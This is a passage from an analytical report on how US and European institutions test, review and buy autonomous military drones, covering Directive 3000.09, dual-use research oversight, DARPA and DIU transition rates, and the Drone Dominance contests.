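A manager can find out whether a system's success depends on the test course by testing it somewhere else. DARPA did this with off-road robots in the early 2000s. In its PerceptOR program, vehicles drove courses their teams had not rehearsed, and officials measured average speed and how often an operator had to step in. The results showed how poor off-road navigation still was. In the successor program, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (2004 to 2008), teams sent in their software and officials ran it on identical robots over ground the teams had never seen.

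AlphaDogfight had less of this protection. Lockheed's team chose its final entry by testing candidates against opponents that resembled its rivals' programs, from starting positions like those in the earlier events. This was sensible preparation for a contest, but a funder could learn little from it about how the software would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

Counting operator interventions, as PerceptOR did, is a flawed way to score a weapon. Every intervention counts as a fault, so a team can improve its score with software that continues when it should request help. The manager needs a separate measure of what happens when the operator steps in, such as how quickly the machine follows commands.

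When teams all converge on one method, it may be the best one, or the scoring rule may favor it. In a simulated contest, the manager can easily check by changing one rule and rerunning the matches. AlphaDogfight's organizers could have given the programs less precise information about the opponent's position, or stopped counting head-on shots, and seen whether Heron still won. If a small change reverses the ranking, the winner was the team best suited to the original scoring rule, and the manager should be slow to drop the others. Keeping a team with a different method for one more phase is a reasonable precaution when its result is close.

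The most serious sign is that no result would have stopped the program. A manager can guard against this by writing down, before a phase starts, what outcome would end the work, and keeping that statement on file with any later revisions. Someone other than the manager should also hold a copy, since managers' careers and reputations are tied to their programs. For the camera drone, the statement might be that the program ends unless at least one team's drone lands within two seconds of an order to stop, however well the drones fly.

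## Reviewing research that is called dual-use

A program manager decides whether a technology works well enough to continue, but other people decide whether anyone should build it. The research they review is often labeled "dual-use". That label can help a proposal win a small-business competition, but in a review it is a warning that harmless-looking research could end up in a weapon.

Suppose a university group writes software that locates and names each object in a drone's video and estimates its distance. The group can describe this as perception for navigation in cluttered places, since a drone has to detect a truck to avoid hitting it. It can also describe nearly the same program as detecting and tracking vehicles for attack, which would mainly require adding pictures of tanks to the training data. In the United States, five sets of people could stop the work or send it back.

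| Review | What triggers it | What reviewers examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Research on people, or on data that identifies them | Risks to the participants, and their consent | What anyone later does with the results |
| Funder's ethical and legal review | An application for money | Compliance with the funder's own rules | In US defense research, usually the eventual use |
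| Export control | Sending controlled technology abroad, or sharing it with a foreigner at home | What the item is, who will get it and why | Published research, and use by the country's own forces |
| Pentagon's senior review | An autonomous weapon nearing formal development or fielding | Human judgment, reliability, test plans, legality | Earlier research, unarmed systems and exempt weapons |
| Legal review of weapons | A plan to acquire or modify a weapon | Whether forces could use it lawfully | Research that is not yet part of a weapon |

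### Ethics boards and funders

At American universities, an ethics board called an institutional review board must approve most federally funded research on people. If a research group films students walking down a corridor to train its software, the board checks that the students agreed and that the group protects the recordings. The board has nothing to review if the group films only trees and parked cars.

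The board would treat the navigation and attack versions alike. Under the federal rule, members should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh risks. A member who realizes that the students are standing in for enemy soldiers therefore cannot count that against the project.

Funders could consider how research will eventually be used, but a defense funder has little reason to object to a military use. Under a 2023 policy, the Defense Department reviews professors' foreign ties before it awards a grant for fundamental research, because it does not want rival governments to benefit. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, restricts the services to considering support for weapons that are technically feasible, lawful and consistent with its standards. But the directive applies to weapon systems, so it does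 not cover a grant for research on perception in cluttered places.

### Export control

The State Department controls exports of military items, including fire-control equipment, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use goods and technology. An exporter may need a license to send controlled technology abroad or share it with a foreign student in an American laboratory. Both sets of rules exclude fundamental research, broadly meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A research group can lose this exclusion if it gives a sponsor the right to block publication.

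If the group publishes its program as navigation research, it normally needs no license, and an arms maker in another country can download the code. If it develops the same program as a component of a guided weapon, it may need a license before a foreign doctoral student can join the project. Officials would examine the weapon component more closely, even though the published version could spread much further. They have no authority over a sale to the US Army.

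### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon's senior review is the only one of the five designed specifically for autonomy. Under the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the policy under secretary, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must give a second approval.

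Formal development of a major program doesn't start until Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering a product for production. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Generally, budget categories 6.1 to 6.4 fund work before this point and 6.5 funds work after it. A team can therefore take its software from a university grant to an armed prototype before the directive requires any senior official to approve it.

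Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department buys it, and the definition expressly includes prototypes. Armed autonomous drones bought with research money need approval if a unit takes them on operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

Before formal development, the officials must verify that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force;
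- the weapon will break off or request instructions if it cannot stay within the time and area its commander intended;
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets;
- the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures;
- there are plans for realistic testing and, if the weapon uses AI, for following the department's AI ethics principles;
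- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers require, among other things, that the program has demonstrated it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior, and that it has a way to monitor changes in how and where forces use the weapon.

Four groups of weapons do not need these approvals:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
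- Weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a crewed vehicle or ship, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be supervising, and the targets must be materiel, meaning equipment.
- Weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment, under the same two conditions.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

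The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

An approved weapon needs approval again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside what officials approved. A working group from seven offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. The organization that wants the weapon therefore makes the first judgment about whether it needs review.

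### What the label changes

The same perception software could fall under several of these rules. On an unarmed scout, it is outside the directive. On an armed drone that shows the boxes to an operator, who picks one to attack, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive allows such weapons to identify and prioritize possible targets. That weapon needs no senior approval. A drone that attacks any tank it finds needs approval twice. The operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" in advance, but under the directive, a type of target, such as a model of tank, is too general to count as the operator's selection.

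Whether a drone counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on its operating instructions as much as its engineering. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and, according to the company, work in teams under one operator. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether each drone attacked, so a drone that could plausibly count as autonomous was reportedly working as a semi-autonomous one. Contractors will often describe products in whatever terms win contracts, according to the same article.

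Even a careful description of a weapon may not stay accurate in combat. Suppose a commander sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. If it may, the drones are choosing among vehicles that no person has matched to the original group, and a weapon described as semi-autonomous is doing something close to autonomous targeting.

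The directive has two safeguards against labels chosen for convenience. Without specific approval, combatant commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside an exemption. The department's acquisition guidance must also require a written explanation of why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor should compare both explanations with the software's actual modes and the company's sales material, and look more closely at any weapon that its maker advertises as autonomous but the program office files as semi-autonomous.

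These defenses apply only to the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken part in armed drone operations.

### The directive in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 revision mostly made the procedure easier to follow. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The text did not change in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 version as the latest.

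Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment over the use of force. The memo may show what the department's leaders want, but it did not reissue the directive, which still contains the requirement.

The presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on September 3. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up the use of AI while keeping fielded systems "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing. He was concerned that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk, and asked how the department would limit the danger if it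 shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton, who write on weapons reviews, were still citing the 2023 text on September 23, after the deadline. A program office should keep using that version until a new one appears, then check the new version's exemptions first, because a small change to them could remove a whole class of weapons from review.

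In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would put the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is more specific than the directive about human judgment. It would require records of how a system selected its targets and ways for an operator to supervise the system, end an attack and take manual control. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to confirm that the weapons work, though the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

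### Lawyers and new weapons

The legal review is older than any policy on autonomy. The United States has conducted one as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Lawyers determine whether forces could use a weapon lawfully, so they might reject one that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members, including most of Europe, to make a similar check when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon.

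The legal review overlaps with the senior one. Lawyers give a preliminary opinion before formal development and a full one before fielding. They would review the perception software as part of an armed drone but would have no reason to see it while it was a navigation project.

### How biology does it

American biologists face review much earlier. Under a 2012 policy that the government extended to universities two years later, reviewers looked for "dual use research of concern", meaning work that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and could produce any of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment. Scientists had to notify their university of such work, and a university committee assessed the risk and agreed on a plan with the funder to reduce it.

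An experiment's expected result triggered this review, whatever the scientist's stated purpose. Someone who wanted to make influenza more contagious in order to design a better vaccine still went before the committee.

A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, the President ordered the White House science office to replace it and paused federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this kind. The order changed which experiments the government would fund, but kept the principle that some biology needs scrutiny whatever its purpose.

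No US policy lists autonomous capabilities, such as following a person through a crowd without a radio link, that would require a committee to review a federal grant proposal. The closest policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, applies only once there is a weapon.

Copying the biology policy would be difficult. A laboratory knows whether it has a listed virus, but a perception program has nothing comparable to list, because recognizing trucks more accurately helps both delivery drones and armed ones. A useful list would have to name combinations of capabilities, such as recognizing particular people and pursuing them, and even those are used in search and rescue.

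### European funders and German universities

The European Union sets limits at the funding stage. The European Defence Fund pays for joint defense research and development, with a budget of nearly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The European Commission also screens proposals for ethical problems and can reject them before it signs a grant.

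This exclusion is stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which such a weapon could go ahead with senior approval, but it is narrow. The fund can pay for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. The word "possibility" suggests that a weapon may qualify for funding if an operator could intervene, even if the operator seldom would. A developer could also argue that a drone hunting tanks strikes equipment, though there are people inside. The exclusion would not cover the perception software unless the proposal were for an excluded weapon.

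Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, requires its projects to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The Commission has interpreted this as a rule about a project's aims, so researchers can work on technology with military uses as long as those aims are civilian. The group could get Horizon money for navigation but not for targeting. Once it had published the navigation results, a defense company could build on them.

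The Commission wants to loosen this rule. In April 2025 it proposed letting the European Innovation Council, which backs start-ups, support companies that have defense uses in mind. In July 2025 it proposed opening Horizon's successor, due to start in 2028, to dual-use work. Supporters argue that the separation wastes public money because defense and civilian projects pay for similar research. Several university associations opposed such a change when the Commission consulted on it in 2024. Military aims can bring secrecy and export restrictions, which make open international projects harder.

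Some German universities have adopted a civil clause, a commitment in their own rules to research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and several dozen institutions followed. The clauses differ in wording and in whether anyone checks compliance. A university that judges projects by their aim would probably accept navigation research funded by a defense ministry, while one that judges them by their funding source might reject it. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia required civil clauses in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019, and Bavaria banned them in 2024.

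Germany also has the nearest European counterpart to the American biology committees. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that institutions set up ethics committees for research with security risks in any field. Autonomy researchers can take projects to these committees, which mostly give advice and depend heavily on researchers to recognize security risks in their own work.

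### How often reviewers change anything

There is no public evidence about the results of the Pentagon's senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. Congress should know more. Since the defense act for fiscal year 2025, the department has had to send the defense committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a later act requires it to notify Congress of waivers. Neither requirement produces a public count of weapons that officials rejected or sent back for changes.

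The other reviews are not much better documented. Export licensing statistics can show how many applications officials refuse, but not how many projects universities dropped to avoid the licensing process. No one has systematically counted the projects that German civil clauses stopped. American ethics boards almost certainly stop no research because of its military use, since under their rules they should not consider it.

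A US review of biology research had the power to stop projects, and it initially stopped some that health officials wanted. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, which affected about twenty projects. Some of these were developing mice that could catch MERS, because scientists needed such mice to test treatments. The National Institutes of Health soon let several projects resume.

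In a gentler experiment at Stanford University, applicants to a large AI grant program had to describe the risks their project posed to society and discuss them with a faculty panel before receiving any money. After the first year, 58 percent of the researchers surveyed felt that the process had influenced their project's design. The group was small, so the true figure could plausibly be from 37 to 77 percent, and people may overstate how much they learned from a compulsory exercise. Still, dual use was among the problems the panel raised most often, at a stage when the projects were easy to change.

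Counting refusals would not show how much a review matters, because a service may improve a weapon before submitting it, never submit one that would fail, or redescribe one to avoid the review. Telling these cases apart would require the successive versions of a proposal and the reasons for each change, which a review office could easily keep.

### Too late, or too early

Wood and Hamilton argue that reviewing a system at the end of development leaves purchasing officials far behind the technology, and that any defect the reviewers find forces the developer to redo every later version built on it. Learned software makes both problems worse, because militaries want to retrain it on recent battlefield data and a small change in the data can alter its behavior. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review happens during development.

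This would probably catch some problems sooner, since the legal, senior and testing reviews all draw on the same evidence. But the advisers could not stop anything, because the firm would decide whether to use their input. They would also arrive after the university group had finished its work.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that someone should have the power to refuse much earlier. They note that a university could refuse when a researcher accepts military money, chooses a license, or signs a partnership with a defense firm, but usually leaves these decisions to the researcher. They propose committees that could block a transfer or deployment when its risk passes a preset threshold. Communities exposed to the weapons would hold some of the votes, and decisions could be appealed.

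Their argument about competition is the most persuasive. An institution that declines military work loses the money to a less scrupulous rival. A dispute in February 2026 illustrates the problem, though it involved an AI company. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that allowed "any lawful use".

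Sahoo and colleagues also offer a small mathematical model of why ethics rules fail without authority. If *n* people in a chain share responsibility equally, and α is the probability that each additional person coordinates with the others, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

α^(*n* − 1) / *n*

With the default values of six people and α = 0.95, enforcement is about 13 percent. Institutions in the model also choose how much restraint to show on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the default costs and rewards they settle at 0.15. The product of the two, about 2 percent, is the share of harm prevented when everyone completes the ethics paperwork. For a chain with a veto, the model sets enforcement at 100 percent and restraint at the level the rule requires. The benefit of the veto is therefore an assumption, and the numbers are illustrative.

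Their proposal also has a gap for software. The committees would control transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication. Once the group posts its perception code online, anyone can use it, and the committees have no transfer left to block.

Opponents of early review can reply that nobody knows the end use at that stage. A committee examining Stanford's entry in DARPA's 2005 desert race might reasonably have predicted robot trucks for the Army, given the military prize and Congress's goal of unmanned combat vehicles, but the best-known descendant of that work is a taxi service. The MERS mice show that stopping useful research does harm, even when reviewers have a list and a good reason for caution. Almost every project in general-purpose perception has some military use, so a committee would have to approve some risky projects to avoid refusing most of the field, and refuse others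 for its review to have any effect.

An institution could review research whenever an event changes what the software is for, instead of only at the start of research or the end of development, the two options both sides consider. In the example, such events would include adding pictures of tanks to the training data, taking on a weapons maker as a partner, or putting the program on an armed drone. A reviewer can observe each of these without predicting anything, and at present none of them necessarily triggers a review of the software's purpose. The Pentagon already requires a new approval when an approved weapon's targets or algorithms change substantially. A funder could similarly require a research group to report such a change and have someone outside the project examine it before the next grant payment.

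## Moving a prototype into purchase

A drone can pass every test and review and still have no buyer. A company like the maker of the camera-navigation drone has five main ways to cross the gap between research money and purchase money, known as the valley of death.

| Route | Where the money comes from | What the firm needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on production under an other transaction agreement | The military organization that wants the product | A successful prototype, won in competition |
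| Bridge fund | A central fund for early purchases | A finished product |
| SBIR Phase III | Any buyer with a budget | Earlier SBIR work |
| Strategic breakthrough award | SBIR money and an equal match | An acquisition official's promise to request a budget line |
| Purchase commitment | A sum the department announces in advance | A place among the winners of a test |

Follow-on production lets a company skip a second competition but comes with no dedicated funding. DIU moved 62 prototype agreements into production between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, according to GAO. A ceiling is the most the department may spend under a contract, so its actual purchases could be much smaller. Because DIU's partners paid for most of the prototypes, this route favors products that some military office wanted from the start.

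One bridge fund, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, dates from fiscal year 2022. It pays small firms, and other nontraditional contractors with no more than $500 million in defense contracts, to start production before money is available through the yearly budget. GAO reports that small companies have used it to deliver more mine-detecting sensors for uncrewed vessels. The fund is for products that have finished development, so if a camera drone still responds too slowly to an order to stop, the company has to fix that with other money or sell the drone as it is.

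Agencies may give SBIR firms Phase III contracts without competition. The April 2026 law that renewed the program requires training so that contracting officers know about these awards, which suggests Congress thought many did not. The department must also set up a way for small firms to reach the program offices that might buy from them.

### Strategic breakthrough awards

The same law created strategic breakthrough awards of up to $30 million each. The number the department can make depends on a 0.5 percent limit, but accounts differ on what the percentage applies to. The Congressional Research Service describes it as 0.5 percent of an agency's SBIR funds. All agencies together awarded $4.4 billion through SBIR in fiscal year 2022, so on that reading the limit for the whole government would be $22 million, less than one award of the maximum size.

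The law that the U.S. Congress passed applies the 0.5 percent to an agency's entire outside research budget, although the money comes out of its SBIR share. That share is at least 3.2 percent of the budget, so an agency that sets aside the minimum can spend about 16 percent of its SBIR money on breakthrough awards (0.5 divided by 3.2). The Defense Department spends about $3.1 billion a year on SBIR and its sister program together, so it could spend roughly $425 million on breakthrough awards, enough for 14 awards of the maximum size.

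To qualify, a firm must already have won a Phase II award and must match the new award dollar for dollar with new private or government money. For a defense firm, at least a fifth of the match must come from Defense Department money outside SBIR, which is $6 million for a full award. A senior acquisition official must also commit to including the product in a program objective memorandum. The agency has 90 days from receiving the proposal to complete the contract, and the project can last up to four years.

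Such an award could fund the camera-drone company through the two-year wait, but only once it had found an official willing to request the money. It would not help a company whose users like its product but have no influence over the budget. Firms with only military customers can still compete, because the matching funds may come entirely from government.

### What counts as a transition

DIU reported that 51 percent of its projects with at least one completed prototype went into production. Prototyping programs overseen by the under secretary for research reported higher rates of 84 percent in fiscal year 2023 (42 of 50 projects) and 79 percent in 2024 (11 of 14). These figures do not show that the under secretary's managers are better at getting prototypes into use.

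DIU counts a production award or contract as a success. The under secretary's office counts the transfer of a prototype to a service's program of record, even if no one has bought anything yet. It counts a prototype as a failure if it missed its technical goals or did not "inform" a service's program. Under the office's definitions, a prototype that met its technical goals and informed a program without joining it is neither a success nor a failure.

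The transition rate also depends on whether one counts prototypes or projects. Of the six DIU projects that GAO examined, four had clearly finished all their prototypes, nine in total. Five of the nine prototypes went into production, a rate of 56 percent. But a project can pay several companies, and three of the four projects had at least one prototype that went into production, a rate of 75 percent. The fourth project, a more fuel-efficient aircraft design, led to an Air Force contract for further prototyping. Counting that contract as a transition raises the project rate to 100 percent.

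Even with identical definitions, a high transition rate could mean that managers chose safe projects. In the under secretary's largest prototyping program, Defense Innovation Acceleration, the services typically pay at least half the cost of each project. A service that has paid half probably has a use in mind, so the program starts with projects that are likely to transition. This is a sensible way to meet known needs but would be a poor way to explore, and managers judged by the rate have a reason to turn down unusual projects. To check for this, an evaluator should look at the proposals the program rejected and at how much about each accepted project was still unproven.

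The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve paid for joint experiments, and Army officials had seen it as free money. In fiscal year 2023, 19 of its 23 projects transitioned, but in June 2025 the department proposed canceling it. An official told GAO that the fund was no longer a priority for senior leaders. Navy officials had complained that its projects did not always match Navy priorities. The 2024 figure of 11 out of 14 excludes this fund because its projects from that year had not finished.

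The fund was meant for technology that several services would use. Such technology is especially hard to hand over because no single service has to pay for it. Officials gave GAO the example of the Joint Fires Network, a prototype whose development the under secretary's office had to lead because it was unclear which service should.

### DARPA's record

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA completed successfully between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. The auditors could not calculate a reliable transition rate because DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently. They also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, left it to program managers and gave them little training for it.

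The auditors then studied ten of the programs, chosen at random, and identified four factors that helped technology reach users. The most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. The sample is small, but the finding fits DIU's experience with the targeting project whose military partner had already planned funding for a purchase.

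If demand at the outset largely decides which programs succeed, DARPA could raise its transition rate by choosing only problems that already have a buyer. It would then do less of the high-risk work it exists for. Its desert races of 2004 and 2005 gave the Army few unmanned vehicles but helped start the self-driving car industry, a result that would not appear in a count of acquisition programs.

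GAO made a more modest request, that DARPA assess each program's transition plan during its regular milestone reviews. The Defense Department replied that the director already discussed the subject throughout a program and declined to require more. In June 2018 a DARPA representative said no further action was planned, and GAO closed all three of its recommendations as not implemented. The department set up a group in 2024 to track transitions across its research, and that work was still under way in August 2025. It is therefore still easier to give examples of DARPA's effect on what the military buys than to measure it.

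### Replicator and its successors

The Defense Department launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within 24 months. The program relied on pressure from senior officials. A steering group under the deputy secretary of defense ran it, and a DIU-led working group carried it out. In January 2024 DIU asked companies for small uncrewed boats, and by August it had signed agreements with some of the companies. The deadline favored companies with a product that was nearly ready, since two years leaves little time for research.

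Pressure from senior leaders lasts only as long as they stay in their posts. In January 2025, days before a new administration took office, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about whether Replicator would survive. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced it later that year.

The department has since assigned drone purchasing to a "portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, an office led by Owen West. In November 2026 the department announced that this office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which covers the Middle East, for about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reproduces the breakdown. More than 24,000 of the systems were defenses against drones. The rest were about 1,300 one-way attack drones, which destroy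 themselves when they hit, and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. The total therefore overstates the number of autonomous weapons fielded by a factor of almost twenty. It also doesn't show how many of the delivered systems worked.

### Drone Dominance

West's other major purchasing effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys drones through contests called Gauntlets. The department announces prices and quantities before companies compete, so it calls the program an "advanced market commitment," meaning a promise made in advance to buy products that pass a stated test. The department plans to spend $1.1 billion over four phases and wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Each phase includes a Gauntlet and ends when the winners deliver their drones.

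In an ordinary purchase, a company has little reason to build a factory until it has a contract. Here it can calculate how much it would earn by winning and show investors the figure. It also keeps any savings, since the price is the same whatever the drone costs to make.

The first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in early 2026, was fairly easy. Drones had to find stationary targets up to 10 kilometers away, with no jamming, and another target in an urban setting, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. Only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers. Eleven companies made the leaderboard, and the department ordered about 30,000 drones. Roblin (2026) reported in August, in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, that a shortage of parts had then slowed deliveries.

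S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), a call issued through a Navy-run contracting program, sets out the terms of the second phase:

| | Long-range strike | Close quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5 to 20 kilometers | Under 2 kilometers |
| Targets | People, equipment, light and heavy armor | Mainly people, some light vehicles |
| Price per drone | $4,500 | $3,500 |
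| Order for each of five winners | 8,000 for first place, down to 4,000 for fifth | The same |
| Total | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The drones would cost $240 million. Winners must also supply live or training munitions, at $3,250 each, for at least 60 percent of the drones. That adds $117 million and brings the second phase to about $357 million.

The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that 49 companies brought 79 systems to a qualifying event in Michigan in June. Each company had to bring 20 drones at its own expense. Those that advanced received a paid order for 120 drones, and any company that missed the delivery date would lose its place and its payment. Nineteen companies reached the final at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers flew 23 systems. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet'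 for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 systems in the long-range contest reached 15 kilometers.

Nine companies filled the ten winning places because Neros placed in both contests, and the department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them. Applications closed on May 8 and the results came out in mid-September, about four months later. DIU's usual process takes longer than that on average just to sign a prototype agreement.

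The commitment is weaker than its name suggests. The department promises to buy from the highest-ranked companies, so a drone can meet every published requirement and still earn nothing because five others did better. The department does not reveal the full scenarios beforehand, keeps the scoring formula secret, and may change the quantities. Secrecy stops companies from tuning a drone to a known course, which was a weakness of DARPA's early vehicle demonstrations. But it also means that companies must decide whether to invest without knowing how they will rank.

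Legally, all 60,000 drones are prototypes because the department orders them under its authority for prototype projects. It can therefore order more from a successful winner without another competition, possibly before the four phases are over. New companies can still enter later contests, but by then an earlier winner may have a production contract.

### What the contests reward

The published criteria for the second Gauntlet cover mission performance, the opinions of the soldiers who flew the drones, and each company's parts suppliers and production. Mission performance includes speed of deployment, pace of attacks, accuracy and how much attention the drone demands of its operator. The call describes performance under jamming as "paramount".

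The call also lists optional features that could set a drone apart, including automated target recognition, control of several drones by one operator, and software that lets a drone "continue its mission after the command link is severed". Officials expect drones with such features to beat ones that a pilot steers by hand, so companies that want a large order have a strong reason to add autonomy even though the program does not require it.

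Other abilities get less attention:

| Ability | How the call treats it |
|---|---|
| Handling the explosive safely | A condition of entry: a device that shows whether the munition is armed, and a safety review or waiver for live munitions |
| Identifying the right target | Part of the long-range scenario, in which soldiers must "correctly identify" enemy equipment |
| Avoiding harm to civilians | Not among the published criteria |
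| Calling off an attack | Not among the published criteria |

Companies design for the published criteria, even though the secret formula may penalize hitting the wrong target and the close-quarters contest may include bystanders. A company with spare engineering time before the final would therefore do better to improve its drone's performance under jamming than its response to an abort order. These goals can conflict, because a drone that keeps going after losing its link cannot receive the order.

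Directive 3000.09 limits autonomy through its rule on breaking off attacks and its senior review of weapons that select their own targets. Winners must deliver everything within five months or lose 20 percent of the price, which gives them a reason to avoid that review by having an operator select each target. The schedule may therefore hold autonomy back even though the scoring encourages it.

Changes to the test appear to affect how drones rank. The British company Skycutter and its Ukrainian partner won the first Gauntlet with a drone guided through a fiber-optic cable, scoring 99.3. The second contest required a wireless link and tested cable-guided drones with and without the cable. Skycutter finished fourth at long range and missed the leaderboard in close quarters. Its rivals had also improved, so the new rule may not be the reason for its lower placement.

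Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes a "spectrum problem" that limits realistic trials of electronic warfare. This is a serious gap because the program emphasizes jamming, and American start-ups' drones failed under jamming in Ukraine.

The third phase opened for applications in September 2026. NSTXL's *Drone Dominance*, the page where companies apply, includes documents on software safety for armed drones, among them a guide to the data vendors need for a safety approval. If the program requires that approval for entry, it could get companies to add safety features they would not add to win points, much as DARPA's Urban Challenge did with the emergency stop. The program could also pay for such features directly by committing to buy drones that have them.

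### Speed and immature technology

Officials want a faster way to buy drones because the department's largest programs are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

GAO's evidence on fast programs suggests a different cause of delay, which is immature technology. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a pathway for prototypes and purchases that the department intends to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with technology that was immature, meaning it still needed substantial development. Nine programs that started with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Some programs have ended without producing anything that forces could use. GAO recommended that fast programs start with mature technology and develop immature technology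 separately, and the department agreed.

Drone Dominance largely follows that advice, since a drone has to fly to win. But the program pays for almost no research. An ability that no company has already developed, and that the contest does not reward, will not appear in the drones the department buys. Developing it takes separate research money, and someone then has to write it into a later contest.

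Speed also limits what a contest can reveal about reliability. Soldiers made 1,858 flights with 23 systems, or about 81 flights each. Suppose one system never attacked the wrong target in 81 flights. Its true error rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

In an order of 8,000 drones, that would be about 290. The number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that every flight gave the drone a chance to make the mistake and that battle is no harder than the contest.

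Later phases will make the problem worse in one way, because the department wants companies to improve their drones within weeks. A change to the target-recognition software can introduce a fault that the tested version did not have, and the company may then install the faulty version on thousands of drones. The department could limit the danger by testing each new version on the same targets before units receive it, which would take far less time than another Gauntlet. It could also count failures in use when it ranks companies for the next order. The penalties in the second call are for late delivery and for parts that break the supply rules.

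## Measuring whether funding changed what was built

A company can win a contest and deliver thousands of drones that it would have built anyway, so sales and transition rates cannot show whether funding changed what was built. To judge a funding pipeline, an evaluator has to compare what people built with what they would have built without it.

### Additionality, amount and direction

Economists use the term "additionality" for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose an agency funds ten small companies and six build a working drone, while four of ten similar companies that narrowly missed an award also build one. The agency can truthfully report six successes, but its funding added only about two.

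Those two extra drones are a change in the amount of innovation. Funding can also change its direction, meaning which kinds of technology people build. Suppose five of the six funded drones hunt vehicles and one carries medical supplies, while the four unfunded drones split evenly between the two jobs. The share that hunts vehicles is 83 percent with funding and 50 percent without it. An agency could shift the direction without increasing the amount if the companies would have built six drones either way.

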